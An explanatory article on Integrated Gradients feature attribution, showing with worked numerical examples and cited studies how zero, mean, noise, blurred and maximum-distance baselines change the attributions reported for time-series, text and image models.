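# How the Choice of Baseline Changes What Integrated Gradients Reports on Time Series and Language

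## What does Integrated Gradients compute, and why does it need a baseline?

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. A neural network turns a list of numbers, which may encode a sentence or a heart recording, into an output such as a translation or a diagnosis. It does this using a very large number of weights adjusted during training, and reading the weights seldom shows why a particular input led to a particular output. IG compares the model's output for that input with its output for a second, reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the parts of the original input. Whoever runs the method has to choose the baseline, and the result depends on that choice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard account of IG and tests it on image, text and chemistry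 models. Researchers have since applied it to electrocardiograms, sensor readings and large language models.

IG gives each feature, meaning each entry of the input, a score called an attribution. The score measures how much the feature raised (if positive) or lowered (if negative) the model's output on this one input. Formally, the model is a function $F$ from $n$ input numbers to a single output number, and the attributions for the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ are a list of $n$ scores. If a model has several outputs, such as a classifier with one probability per class, the user picks one, normally the probability of the predicted class.

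An example from the 2017 paper illustrates why people want such scores. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for. IG attributed the "numeric" predictions largely to phrases like "how many", as expected. It also showed that in one question the name "charles" had become a trigger for the yes/no class, which an accuracy figure would not have revealed.

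### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

Attribution is easy for a linear model $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$ because feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$ to the output. Practitioners routinely inspect these products when they debug a model. The gradient extends the idea of a coefficient to nonlinear models. Its entries are the partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which give the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves slightly and the others stay fixed. This rate is $w_i$ everywhere in a linear model, but it varies from input to input in a neural network, so the gradient at $x$ describes the network only near $x$.

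This causes trouble once the output has levelled off, which is called saturation. A network that is already 99% confident in a label will be about as confident after a tiny change to any one pixel, so even the pixels that matter most can have gradients near zero. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) checked how common this is by dimming thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They scaled each photograph by a factor $\alpha$ from 0 (black) to 1 (the original) and recorded the network's score for its top label. The score levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them it did so by $\alpha = 0.2$.

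In one photograph tested by Sundararajan and colleagues, the network gave the label "reflex camera" a score of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the label did not depend on them.

The 2017 paper boils the problem down to one variable. Let

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

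where ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Below $x = 1$ this works out to $f(x) = x$; from there on, $f(x) = 1$. So the graph climbs with slope 1 and then goes flat. Now take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and since $x$ is the only feature, $x$ should get the credit. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so the gradient gives it a score of 0, and multiplying the gradient by the input does not help.

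### The formula

IG gets around this by reading the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input instead of only at the end. Writing $x'$ for the baseline, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the path, the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. It equals the baseline when $\alpha = 0$, the input when $\alpha = 1$, and an even blend of the two when $\alpha = 0.5$. The partial derivative is the slope for feature $i$ at one point on the path, and the integral averages that slope over the whole path. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. The factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input, so the feature's score is its average slope times that change. A feature whose value equals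 its baseline value therefore gets a score of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

In the one-variable example, the path consists of the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1.

That score equals the full change in the output. With many features the scores always sum to the full change, a property called completeness, and the proof is short. Let $g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$ be the output at position $\alpha$ on the path. By the chain rule,

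$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. On the right, the integral of the sum is the sum of the integrals, and each of those is one IG score. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

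The theorem requires a certain smoothness, and networks built from ReLUs have kinks. The 2017 paper assumed that it was enough for the function to be continuous and for the kinks to occupy a negligible part of the input space. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this assumption is slightly too weak. The function $\max(x, y)$ satisfies it because the kinks occur only where $x = y$, but the derivatives that IG needs do not exist anywhere on a path along that line. Their corrected version requires a limit on how steep the function can get and a path that is almost entirely free of kinks. Common networks meet the first condition, and a path is unlikely to violate the second.

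### What the baseline stands for

Completeness means that IG scores are in the units of the output and sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so they leave the output at the baseline unexplained. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this by analogy with how people assign blame. People hold a cause responsible by imagining what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence for the model.

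"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives two recommendations for choosing a baseline. The first is to check that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. The difference $F(x) - F(x')$ is then roughly $F(x)$, so the user can read the scores as dividing up the prediction itself, without reference to the baseline.

The second check is that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal", which a near-zero output does not guarantee. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. As a baseline for explaining an elephant photograph, it would pass the first check, but the attributions could then contain traces of the microscope when they should reflect only the elephant picture. For images, the 2017 paper favors an all-black picture but acknowledges that random noise also contains no objects.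 For text, it proposes a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word.

Only the first recommendation can be tested directly, by running the model on a candidate baseline and looking at the output. Deciding whether an input is free of signal requires a judgement about the data, and a black image and an image of noise can both qualify.

### Features in a time series and in text

In a time series, a feature is usually one channel at one time step. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, treat the input as a table with $T$ time steps and $D$ channels, and IG gives each cell $x_{t,d}$ its own score. Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, applied IG to a network that uses air pressure on the surface of a wing section to detect damage in the beam supporting it. With 37 working sensors and 150 readings from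 each, IG gives every sample 5,550 scores. They added up each sensor's scores over time to see which sensors counted most, which leaves the total unchanged. They caution that the scores reflect the sensitivity of the model's output and are not a causal explanation.

Text requires an extra step. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, the embedding, for each one. No token lies 30% of the way between two others, so *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, takes gradients with respect to the embeddings. IG then scores every dimension of every embedding. A single dimension rarely means anything to a reader, so the usual practice is to add up the scores for each token's dimensions, as *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*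 (2021) does. The resulting token scores still satisfy completeness; *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this point for its own variant of IG.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) takes the length of each token's vector of scores instead of summing its entries. If a token had two dimensions with scores of 3 and −4, the sum would be −1 and the length 5. Lengths have no sign, and they generally do not add up to the change in output. Two studies that use the same model, sentence and baseline can therefore report different token scores if one uses sums and the other uses lengths.

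### Why absence is hard to define

A baseline is meant to represent the absence of a feature, which researchers call missingness. The ideas behind IG come from game theory, where absence is easy to define. Each player either joins a group or does not, and the rules specify the group's joint payoff in both cases. A network with 5,550 inputs has no rule for computing an output from 5,549. Every input must have a value, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that a placeholder drawn from the range of valid inputs looks just like a real measurement with the same value.

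*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model trained on health records that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. To this model, a blood sugar of zero means an extreme emergency, not an unknown value. If a patient's record did contain a zero, IG with a zero baseline would attribute none of the predicted danger to blood sugar, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. For images, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) finds no clear justification for any of the usual stand-ins for missing pixels.

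Sequences make this harder, since a signal has several properties that could be absent. Franz and colleagues used three baselines:

- constant zeros, to represent a wing with no aerodynamic load;
- the recorded signal with each sensor's average subtracted, which keeps the fluctuations and removes the differences in level between sensors;
- each sensor's average held constant, which keeps the levels and removes the fluctuations.

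With the second baseline, $x - x'$ is the sensor's average, so IG can only give credit in proportion to that average. With the third, $x - x'$ is the sensor's fluctuation. Each baseline is a sensible way to represent the absence of a different feature of the signal.

In text, deleting a word shifts the words after it and may break the grammar, while keeping its position requires a replacement. Models trained to fill in masked words have a natural one, the mask token, which appears constantly in their training as a sign of missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token of such a model. Models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent.

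A zero baseline can be a poor choice when the absence of a pattern is evidence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner et al., 2025) discusses pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where disease can show up as a lack of the normal pressure waves. A zero baseline resembles the disease, so $x_i - x'_i$ vanishes where it should be largest. The paper distinguishes basic missingness, which requires only a near-neutral output, from semantic missingness, which also requires the baseline to be a plausible input close to the actual one. Under semantic missingness, the right baseline for a diseased recording is a healthy version of it, which contains more signal than the original. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 advice to choose a baseline with a complete absence of signal.

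### The axioms leave the baseline open

The theory behind IG does not resolve this. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the method from axioms, which are properties they think an attribution method should have, including completeness. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the baseline and input differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The gradient fails this requirement in the ReLU example. Sensitivity also requires a zero score for any feature that the function ignores. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if they are built differently. Linearity requires the attributions of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Symmetry preservation requires equal scores for two features that are interchangeable in the model if their values equal each other in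 the input and also in the baseline.

The formula is the Aumann–Shapley rule from economics, which splits the cost of a joint project among participants according to their demands. The 2017 paper claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, but Lerma and Lucas found curved paths that do too. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) showed that the straight line is the only such path among those that never double back if scores must also stay the same under a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius.

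Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) explain in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the economic setting has a clear baseline, zero demand, which costs nothing. Neural networks have no such starting point, and the axioms do not provide one, because they hold for any choice of $x'$. In the ReLU example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 puts the whole path on the flat part of the graph. The score for $x$ drops from 1 to $f(2) - f(1) = 0$, and every axiom still holds. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions with the scores.

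## How can two baselines give different answers for the same prediction?

The IG formula uses the baseline $x'$ twice. The baseline sets the distance $x_i - x'_i$ that multiplies each feature's average gradient, and it sets where the path starts, which affects where IG evaluates the gradients. Together, the distances and gradients determine the sum of the scores, which by completeness equals $F(x) - F(x')$. This total is still worth tracking separately because two baselines can have equal totals and produce very different scores.

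### Distance and total in a linear model

Suppose a model adds three readings of a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius, so that $F(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The readings are 36, 39 and 37, and the output is 112. Every partial derivative is 1 everywhere, so the IG score for each reading is the reading minus its baseline value, $x_i - x'_i$.

With a baseline of zero for every reading, the scores are 36, 39 and 37, or 32%, 35% and 33% of 112. On these figures the readings matter almost equally, and the fever in the second one hardly registers. With a baseline of 37, roughly normal body temperature, the scores are −1, 2 and 0. Now the fever stands out. The total has dropped from 112 to 1, because three normal readings would already produce an output of 111. (Percentages stop being useful here, since the fever accounts for 200% of the total.)

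Both sets of scores are correct. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that the attributions of a linear model are $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and that the product $w_ix_i$ is the special case of a zero baseline. So even these products depend on a baseline, though usually nobody chose it deliberately.

The zero point can also be an arbitrary feature of the measuring scale. Zero kelvins is −273.15 °C, and using it as the baseline would change the three shares to 33.2%, 33.5% and 33.3%. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive scores for this reason. In the paper's linear example, a baseline of average values gives both height and weight a score of zero because the person has average height and weight.

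One axiom requires that scores stay the same when a feature's units change. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also apply it to changes in the feature's zero point. The axiom assumes that the user converts the baseline along with the data, so that 0 °C becomes 273.15 K. A user who enters 0 again after converting the data to kelvin has chosen a new baseline, so the axiom doesn't guarantee the same scores.

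### Where the gradients come from

A linear model's gradients are constant, so it can't show the effect of the path. A simple model that can is the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, where each feature's gradient is the current value of the other feature. Take the input $(2, 1)$, where the output is 2.

From the baseline $(0, 0)$, the path consists of the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1.$$

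From $(1, 0)$, the path is $(1 + \alpha, \alpha)$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\,d\alpha = 1.5.$$

From $(0, 1)$, the path is $(2\alpha, 1)$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 0\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.$$

The output at each of these baselines is 0, and each pair of scores adds up to 2. But the credit is split evenly in one case and one to three in another, and in the last case it all goes to $x_1$.

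The scores of $x_2$ for the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ differ only because of the path. For both baselines, the distance for $x_2$ is 1 and the total is 2. The gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1 along the first path and 1.5 along the second, so the score rises from 1 to 1.5.

These baselines all pass the check that the output at the baseline should be near zero, but so do baselines that give far more extreme scores. Any baseline of the form $(a, 0)$ has an output of 0, and the same integrals give scores of $1 - a/2$ for $x_1$ and $1 + a/2$ for $x_2$. At $a = 4$ the scores are −1 and 3, so $x_1$ now appears to lower the output. Every way of splitting 2 between the features corresponds to some value of $a$. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that, for any path-attribution method, the endpoints determine the total, but the division among features also depends on the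 path between them.

Products like this are a simplified version of a common pattern in sequences, where one element changes the effect of another, as "not" does with "good". In a real network, the path may also run through inputs unlike anything in the training data. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that this can happen even if the baseline and the input are both physically realistic.

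### Blindness to the baseline value

With the baseline $(0, 1)$, IG gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 would double the output. The formula gives a score of zero to any feature that matches its baseline value, whatever its gradient.

In the blood sugar example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a zero baseline gives no credit to a life-threatening reading of 0. If the model predicts danger from blood sugar alone, the attributions sum to zero because the baseline and the patient get the same prediction. They therefore don't explain why the model predicts danger. For the same model, a normal blood sugar baseline gives blood sugar credit for the entire increase in predicted danger. If the model also used other features, the zero baseline would be even more misleading, because those features would share the credit for any remaining difference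 in output.

The same article demonstrates the effect on photographs. With a black baseline, IG does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Readers can pick a different baseline color, but IG then fails to highlight pixels of that color instead, even where they belong to the main object.

Features close to their baseline values lose credit too. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations describing a simplified fluid flow. The system's states form two lobes. Near the center, a slight nudge can decide which lobe the system enters next, and the network's gradients are largest there. But with the average state as the baseline, IG gave all three variables little credit around the center, because the states there are close to the average and IG multiplies gradients by the distance from the baseline. Reading these scores as a measure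 of the forecast's sensitivity would therefore give a nearly reversed picture.

Integrated Gradients gives a feature zero attribution when its value is the same in the baseline and the input, which can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a loan applicant, refused by a model, who can get a high school diploma but can't get younger. They suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

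The model may still use age despite this zero. In the product example with baseline $(0, 1)$, $x_2$ gets no credit, but its value is the gradient for $x_1$ along the whole path. Age could likewise determine how much credit income receives while receiving none itself. The baseline that suits the applicant would therefore be a bad choice for an auditor looking for age discrimination.

### The case for treating baselines as questions

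The loan example suggests that if an attribution explains the difference between two outputs, it answers a contrastive question: why did the model produce this output rather than the other? A different baseline corresponds to a different question, so the scores should change.

Researchers have developed this argument mostly for Shapley values, a method from game theory related to IG. The version closest to IG, Baseline Shapley, switches features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For the product $x_1x_2$, it gives the same three pairs of scores as IG, so the dependence on the baseline isn't specific to IG's straight-line path.

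Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make the fullest case for the contrastive reading. They draw on work in cognitive psychology which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and conclude that whoever wants the explanation should deliberately choose reference inputs that are relevant to the case. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

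They tested the idea on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, which was too high for approval. When the baseline was all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. The same features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the baseline was only accepted applications, which averaged 0.05. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest attribution both times. The increases are small, and partly due to a larger total being divided among the features (0.23 instead of 0.14). But an applicant who saw only the first set of attributions would conclude that credit score and income had nothing to do with the refusal.

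Mamalakis and colleagues give a larger example that uses IG itself. They trained a small network on climate simulations to estimate the global average temperature, with natural fluctuations removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. The network predicted 15.4 °C for the simulated map of 2022, and they explained this one prediction with four baselines.

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Total to divide | Where the scores are most prominent |
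|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

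The Himalayas are among the most important regions for telling 2022 apart from the nineteenth century, but they hardly matter for explaining why the planet isn't at 0 °C. Much of the deep tropics shows the opposite pattern. Mamalakis and colleagues see this as a benefit because a scientist can use one network to investigate several questions. They describe the task as nearly linear, so the distances and totals probably account for most of the differences, and the location of the gradients probably matters less.

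### What a contrastive question requires

This reading works only if the baseline is something a person could sensibly ask about. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) describes a case where a zero baseline fails this condition. Its model receives the shape of a patient's hippocampus, a part of the brain, as a cloud of points in space. Setting a point to zero moves it to the origin, which has no anatomical meaning as a comparison. The paper instead replaces each point with a matching one from a surface that encloses all the patients' shapes, so every patient has the same interpretable reference. The all-zero state of the Lorenz-63 system has a similar defect, because the system never visits it in normal operation.

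An average can also be a problematic baseline. Some Shapley methods compare a prediction with the model's average output, so they explain why the model produced $f(x)$ rather than that average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that there may be no realistic input with that output. For example, if a model nearly always outputs values close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.5 may not match any actual case.

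The question also has to include a reference *input*, because a reference output isn't enough. In the product example, "why 2 rather than 0?" has infinitely many answers, one for each baseline with an output of 0. Similarly, "Why does this recording look diseased rather than healthy?" is incomplete until someone says which healthy recording they mean.

Attribution methods can give different scores even when the function, input and baseline are the same. Sundararajan and Najmi compute scores for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. IG gives 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216, the difference between the function's values at the input and the baseline.

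### The case for removing the choice

Other researchers see the dependence on the baseline as a defect. This view goes back to the original IG paper, in which Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a signal-free baseline. Sundararajan and Taly, two of its three authors, later co-wrote the papers above that defend deliberately chosen baselines. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that the usual vector of zeros can mislead, and proposes choosing a baseline that gives a neutral model output instead of one that represents missing features.

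Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, go further and remove the hand-picked input baseline. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, which they treat as the absence of evidence. The method starts at the input and changes it step by step so that the model's prediction moves toward this uniform one, then integrates the gradients along that path.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) treats robustness to the baseline as a merit and measures it. On 500 images, IG's score on an accuracy test was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. This shows that the method's test scores are stable, but not that its attributions are, because two quite different rankings of the pixels can earn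 similar scores.

This second reading requires one correct notion of neutrality that doesn't depend on what the user wants to know and that leads to one set of scores. The product example shows that a neutral output alone doesn't determine one set of scores. Martino and Tschiatschek's procedure avoids that problem because it also determines where the path ends, but it has its own settings, including limits on how far each step may move the input and the prediction. They also say that what counts as "no evidence" depends on the problem, and that a user could replace the uniform prediction with one that favors a particular alternative class, which brings back the contrastive question.

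Mamalakis and colleagues recommend different baselines for different questions when a model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature. When a model chooses among classes, they think a single uninformative baseline should be enough, because the classes already provide the alternatives. The loan model is evidence against this second claim. Its users only care whether it accepts or rejects, but the choice of reference group still changed which features appeared to matter.

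The contrastive reading seems to describe what IG computes better than the other reading does, since even a linear model's scores depend on the baseline. But it justifies a particular set of scores only if someone wanted that comparison. Many users have no comparison in mind. They want to know which words or time steps mattered, and they run IG with whatever baseline the software supplies, so for them the choice is arbitrary. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that choosing a baseline and interpreting its effects takes extra thought. When no choice is compelling, they suggest averaging over several baselines.

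Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unreported or present the resulting scores as the canonical ones. That seems too lenient, because a study could report that it had compared every hippocampus with a point at the origin, and its readers would still learn nothing useful about the disease.

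## What do zero, noise and blurred baselines each assume?

Users who run IG with no particular comparison in mind usually pick one of a few standard baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) is the best-known catalogue of these. Using Inception V4, an image classifier, it compared a constant color with four alternatives: the valid image farthest from the input (maximum distance), a blurred copy of the input, uniform noise and Gaussian noise. It introduced several of them to fix a defect in another, and it didn't call any of them the best. Time-series researchers can use the same baselines, though they typically choose zero, according to Jang and colleagues.

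A very short series is enough to show how these baselines differ. Take the four readings 12, 8, 12 and 8, which consist of a level of 10 plus a fast oscillation that adds 2 and subtracts 2 in turn. Suppose the model outputs the average of the squared readings, a common measure of a signal's power:

$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2\right) = 104.$$

The level supplies $10^2 = 100$ of this output and the oscillation supplies $2^2 = 4$. The gradient for reading $t$ is $x_t/2$, which averages $(x_t + x'_t)/4$ along the path. Multiplying by the distance $x_t - x'_t$ gives

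$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(x_t^2 - x_t'^2\right).$$

The table shows the results of this formula for six baselines, assuming valid readings run from 0 to 20. Each noise row uses one random draw.

| Baseline | Baseline readings | Output at the baseline | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 36, 16, 36, 16 | 104 |
| Constant mean | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 11, −9, 11, −9 | 4 |
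| Strong blur | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 11, −9, 11, −9 | 4 |
| Maximum distance | 0, 20, 0, 20 | 200 | 36, −84, 36, −84 | −96 |
| Uniform noise | 3, 17, 11, 6 | 113.75 | 33.75, −56.25, 5.75, 7 | −9.75 |
| Gaussian noise around the input | 13, 7, 11, 9 | 105 | −6.25, 3.75, 5.75, −4.25 | −1 |

### Zero and the mean

A zero baseline uses a flat line at zero to represent absence. IG therefore attributes the output to the level of the series as well as its oscillation, and nearly all of the attribution goes to the level. Without the oscillation, each reading would still receive an attribution of 25.

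A zero baseline makes sense if zero means that nothing is happening, as it does for a rain gauge. The meaning of zero is less clear in brain recordings. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which explains a network that detects depression, treats a zero baseline as complete absence of signal. But *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) points out that the activity of a resting brain is rarely flat at zero, so a flat line would be a very unusual recording.

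Preprocessing often standardizes each channel by subtracting the channel's mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then stands for the training mean. If that mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the example series becomes 1, −1, 1, −1, and a baseline of zeros is a flat line at 10 in the original units. The scores are 11, −9, 11 and −9, as in the "constant mean" row, even though the user entered zeros. A silent sensor with a raw reading of 0 would appear as −5.

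The training mean may also differ from the level of the recording. With a training mean of 7, the four readings would score 23.75, 3.75, 23.75 and 3.75, because the scores would include the contribution of the part of the level above 7. Some pipelines instead standardize each recording by its own mean, which removes the level from the input, and no baseline can restore it.

Standardization can change the physical meaning of a baseline. Franz and colleagues meant their zeros to represent no aerodynamic load, but they also standardize every sample. If they set the zeros after that step, the zeros represent an average pressure instead.

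Users can also choose the mean deliberately. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which studies how replacement values affect tests of image explanations, distinguishes the mean of the whole dataset from the local mean of one image. For a sequence, a local mean removes the recording's own average level from the explanation, while a dataset mean removes only the level typical of the dataset. Both baselines are flat, so the explanation includes any variation over time. A reading equal to the mean gets no attribution, even if the model relies on when the signal crosses it.

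An average can also be an impossible input. Higgs and colleagues warn that in systems with many variables, the mean state is often one that never occurs. Still, a mean baseline sometimes works better than zero. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) averaged camera frames from trained agents and found that IG produced fewer artifacts with this average image than with a black one. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes another comparison in which mean baselines improved the results, while zero baselines gave unreliable ones.

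The wing experiment is a real counterpart to the level-and-oscillation example. When Franz and colleagues used each sensor's mean as the baseline, the sensors' summed scores lay mostly between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with roughly −2 to 2 for the zero baseline. The mean baseline also scattered credit over single time steps, while the zero baseline highlighted longer stretches at one of the two wing angles.

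They then had the network classify the baselines. It identified the correct one of six structural states from the sensor means alone about 50% of the time at one wing angle and 62% at the other, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A separate network trained only on the means reached 86.5% and 83.7%, not far below the original network's 91.6% and 89.2% on full recordings. The mean baseline therefore contained much of the evidence and left IG little to attribute, so IG's small scores don't show that the sensors hardly matter.

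The original network's accuracy on the all-zero baseline was 16.7% because it received the same input every time and so always gave the same answer, which was right for one sample in six. The network could still be very confident in that answer, so this accuracy doesn't show that it is undecided at zero.

### Maximum distance

With a constant baseline, integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature whose value equals the baseline. The maximum-distance baseline avoids this by setting each feature to whichever end of its valid range is farther from the input value, so the two always differ by at least half the range.

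But this makes the baseline a distorted copy of the input. In the example, the baseline 0, 20, 0, 20 is the original oscillation turned upside down and made five times as large. Its output is 200, almost twice that of the input, so the scores must add up to −96. The Distill article itself objects that such a baseline contains a lot of information about the original, so the explanation no longer compares the input with a lack of information.

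Pixels have fixed limits, but time series values such as voltages or standardized pressure readings often don't, so the user has to choose a range. If the range in the example were −10 to 30 instead of 0 to 20, every score would change.

### Uniform and Gaussian noise

A uniform noise baseline takes each feature's value at random from its valid range. It treats an absent feature as one whose value is completely unknown. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues say a black baseline may give cleaner pictures of edges than noise does.

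The Distill article notes that a random baseline value can land close to the actual one, and that feature then gets little credit by chance. In the uniform row of the table, the first and third readings are both 12, but the first scores 33.75 and the third only 5.75, because the random draw for the third was 11.

Noise also has a spectrum, which is the amount of power at each frequency. Independent random draws produce white noise, which on average has equal power at every frequency. Many natural recordings have most of their power at low frequencies, so a white-noise baseline contains fast activity that the recording lacks. A network may have learned to associate such activity with a real signal, such as vibration in a machine or muscle movement in a brain recording.

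A noise baseline can even produce a higher output than the real series. In the example, uniform draws between 0 and 20 give an average output of about 133, compared with 104 for the real series, so on average the scores would suggest that the readings lower the output. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) found that uniform noise and maximum-distance baselines often did little or no better than a random control in removal tests on tabular data. They suspect that both can produce values unlike the training data.

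Researchers use the name "Gaussian baseline" for at least three things. The Distill article adds Gaussian noise to the input itself. The depression study, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, draws noise with the mean and variance of the training data, to preserve the general statistical properties of brain recordings while disrupting their patterns over time. *Back to the Baseline* uses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which is much the same as the depression study's version if the data are standardized. But matching the mean and variance doesn't match the spectrum, so the noise may still look nothing like a brain recording.

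A noise baseline centered on the input keeps the level and the oscillation and changes only the exact value of each reading. The noise is as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, so the distance $x_t - x'_t$ averages zero over many draws. In a linear model, the scores therefore average zero too, however large the weights are. In the power example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives every reading an average score of −0.25, whether the reading is 12 or 8. A single draw produces larger scores, but their signs depend on the noise. In the last row of the table, a reading has a positive score only if its random draw was lower than the reading.

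Noise can have a realistic spectrum. One method splits the input into waves of different frequencies and shuffles their phases, or positions relative to each other. *Back to the Baseline* includes an image version of this method. Shuffling preserves the power at each frequency but destroys the original arrangement. The resulting noise would be a poor baseline for a model that only measures rhythm, because the model would give the same output for both the input and the baseline.

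### Blur

A blurred baseline replaces each reading with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors, usually with weights that follow a bell curve. It treats fine detail as missing and keeps whatever changes slowly. In the example, strong blur averages the 12s and 8s to 10. The level is then in both the baseline and the input, so it gets no credit, and IG divides only the 4 units of output that come from the oscillation. With a zero baseline, IG divides all 104 units, including the 100 from the level.

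The Distill article likewise warns that, for images, blur favors high-frequency information. Blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbors, so the pixel is close to its baseline value and gets little attribution. In a sequence, the same happens to levels, plateaus and slow drifts. A symmetric blur doesn't alter a perfectly steady trend, except near the ends of the series. Steady warming in a temperature record would therefore get almost no attribution, even if the model's prediction depended on nothing else. Blur is a reasonable baseline for explaining a brief spike on a slowly changing background, but a poor one if the prediction depends on a sustained rise.

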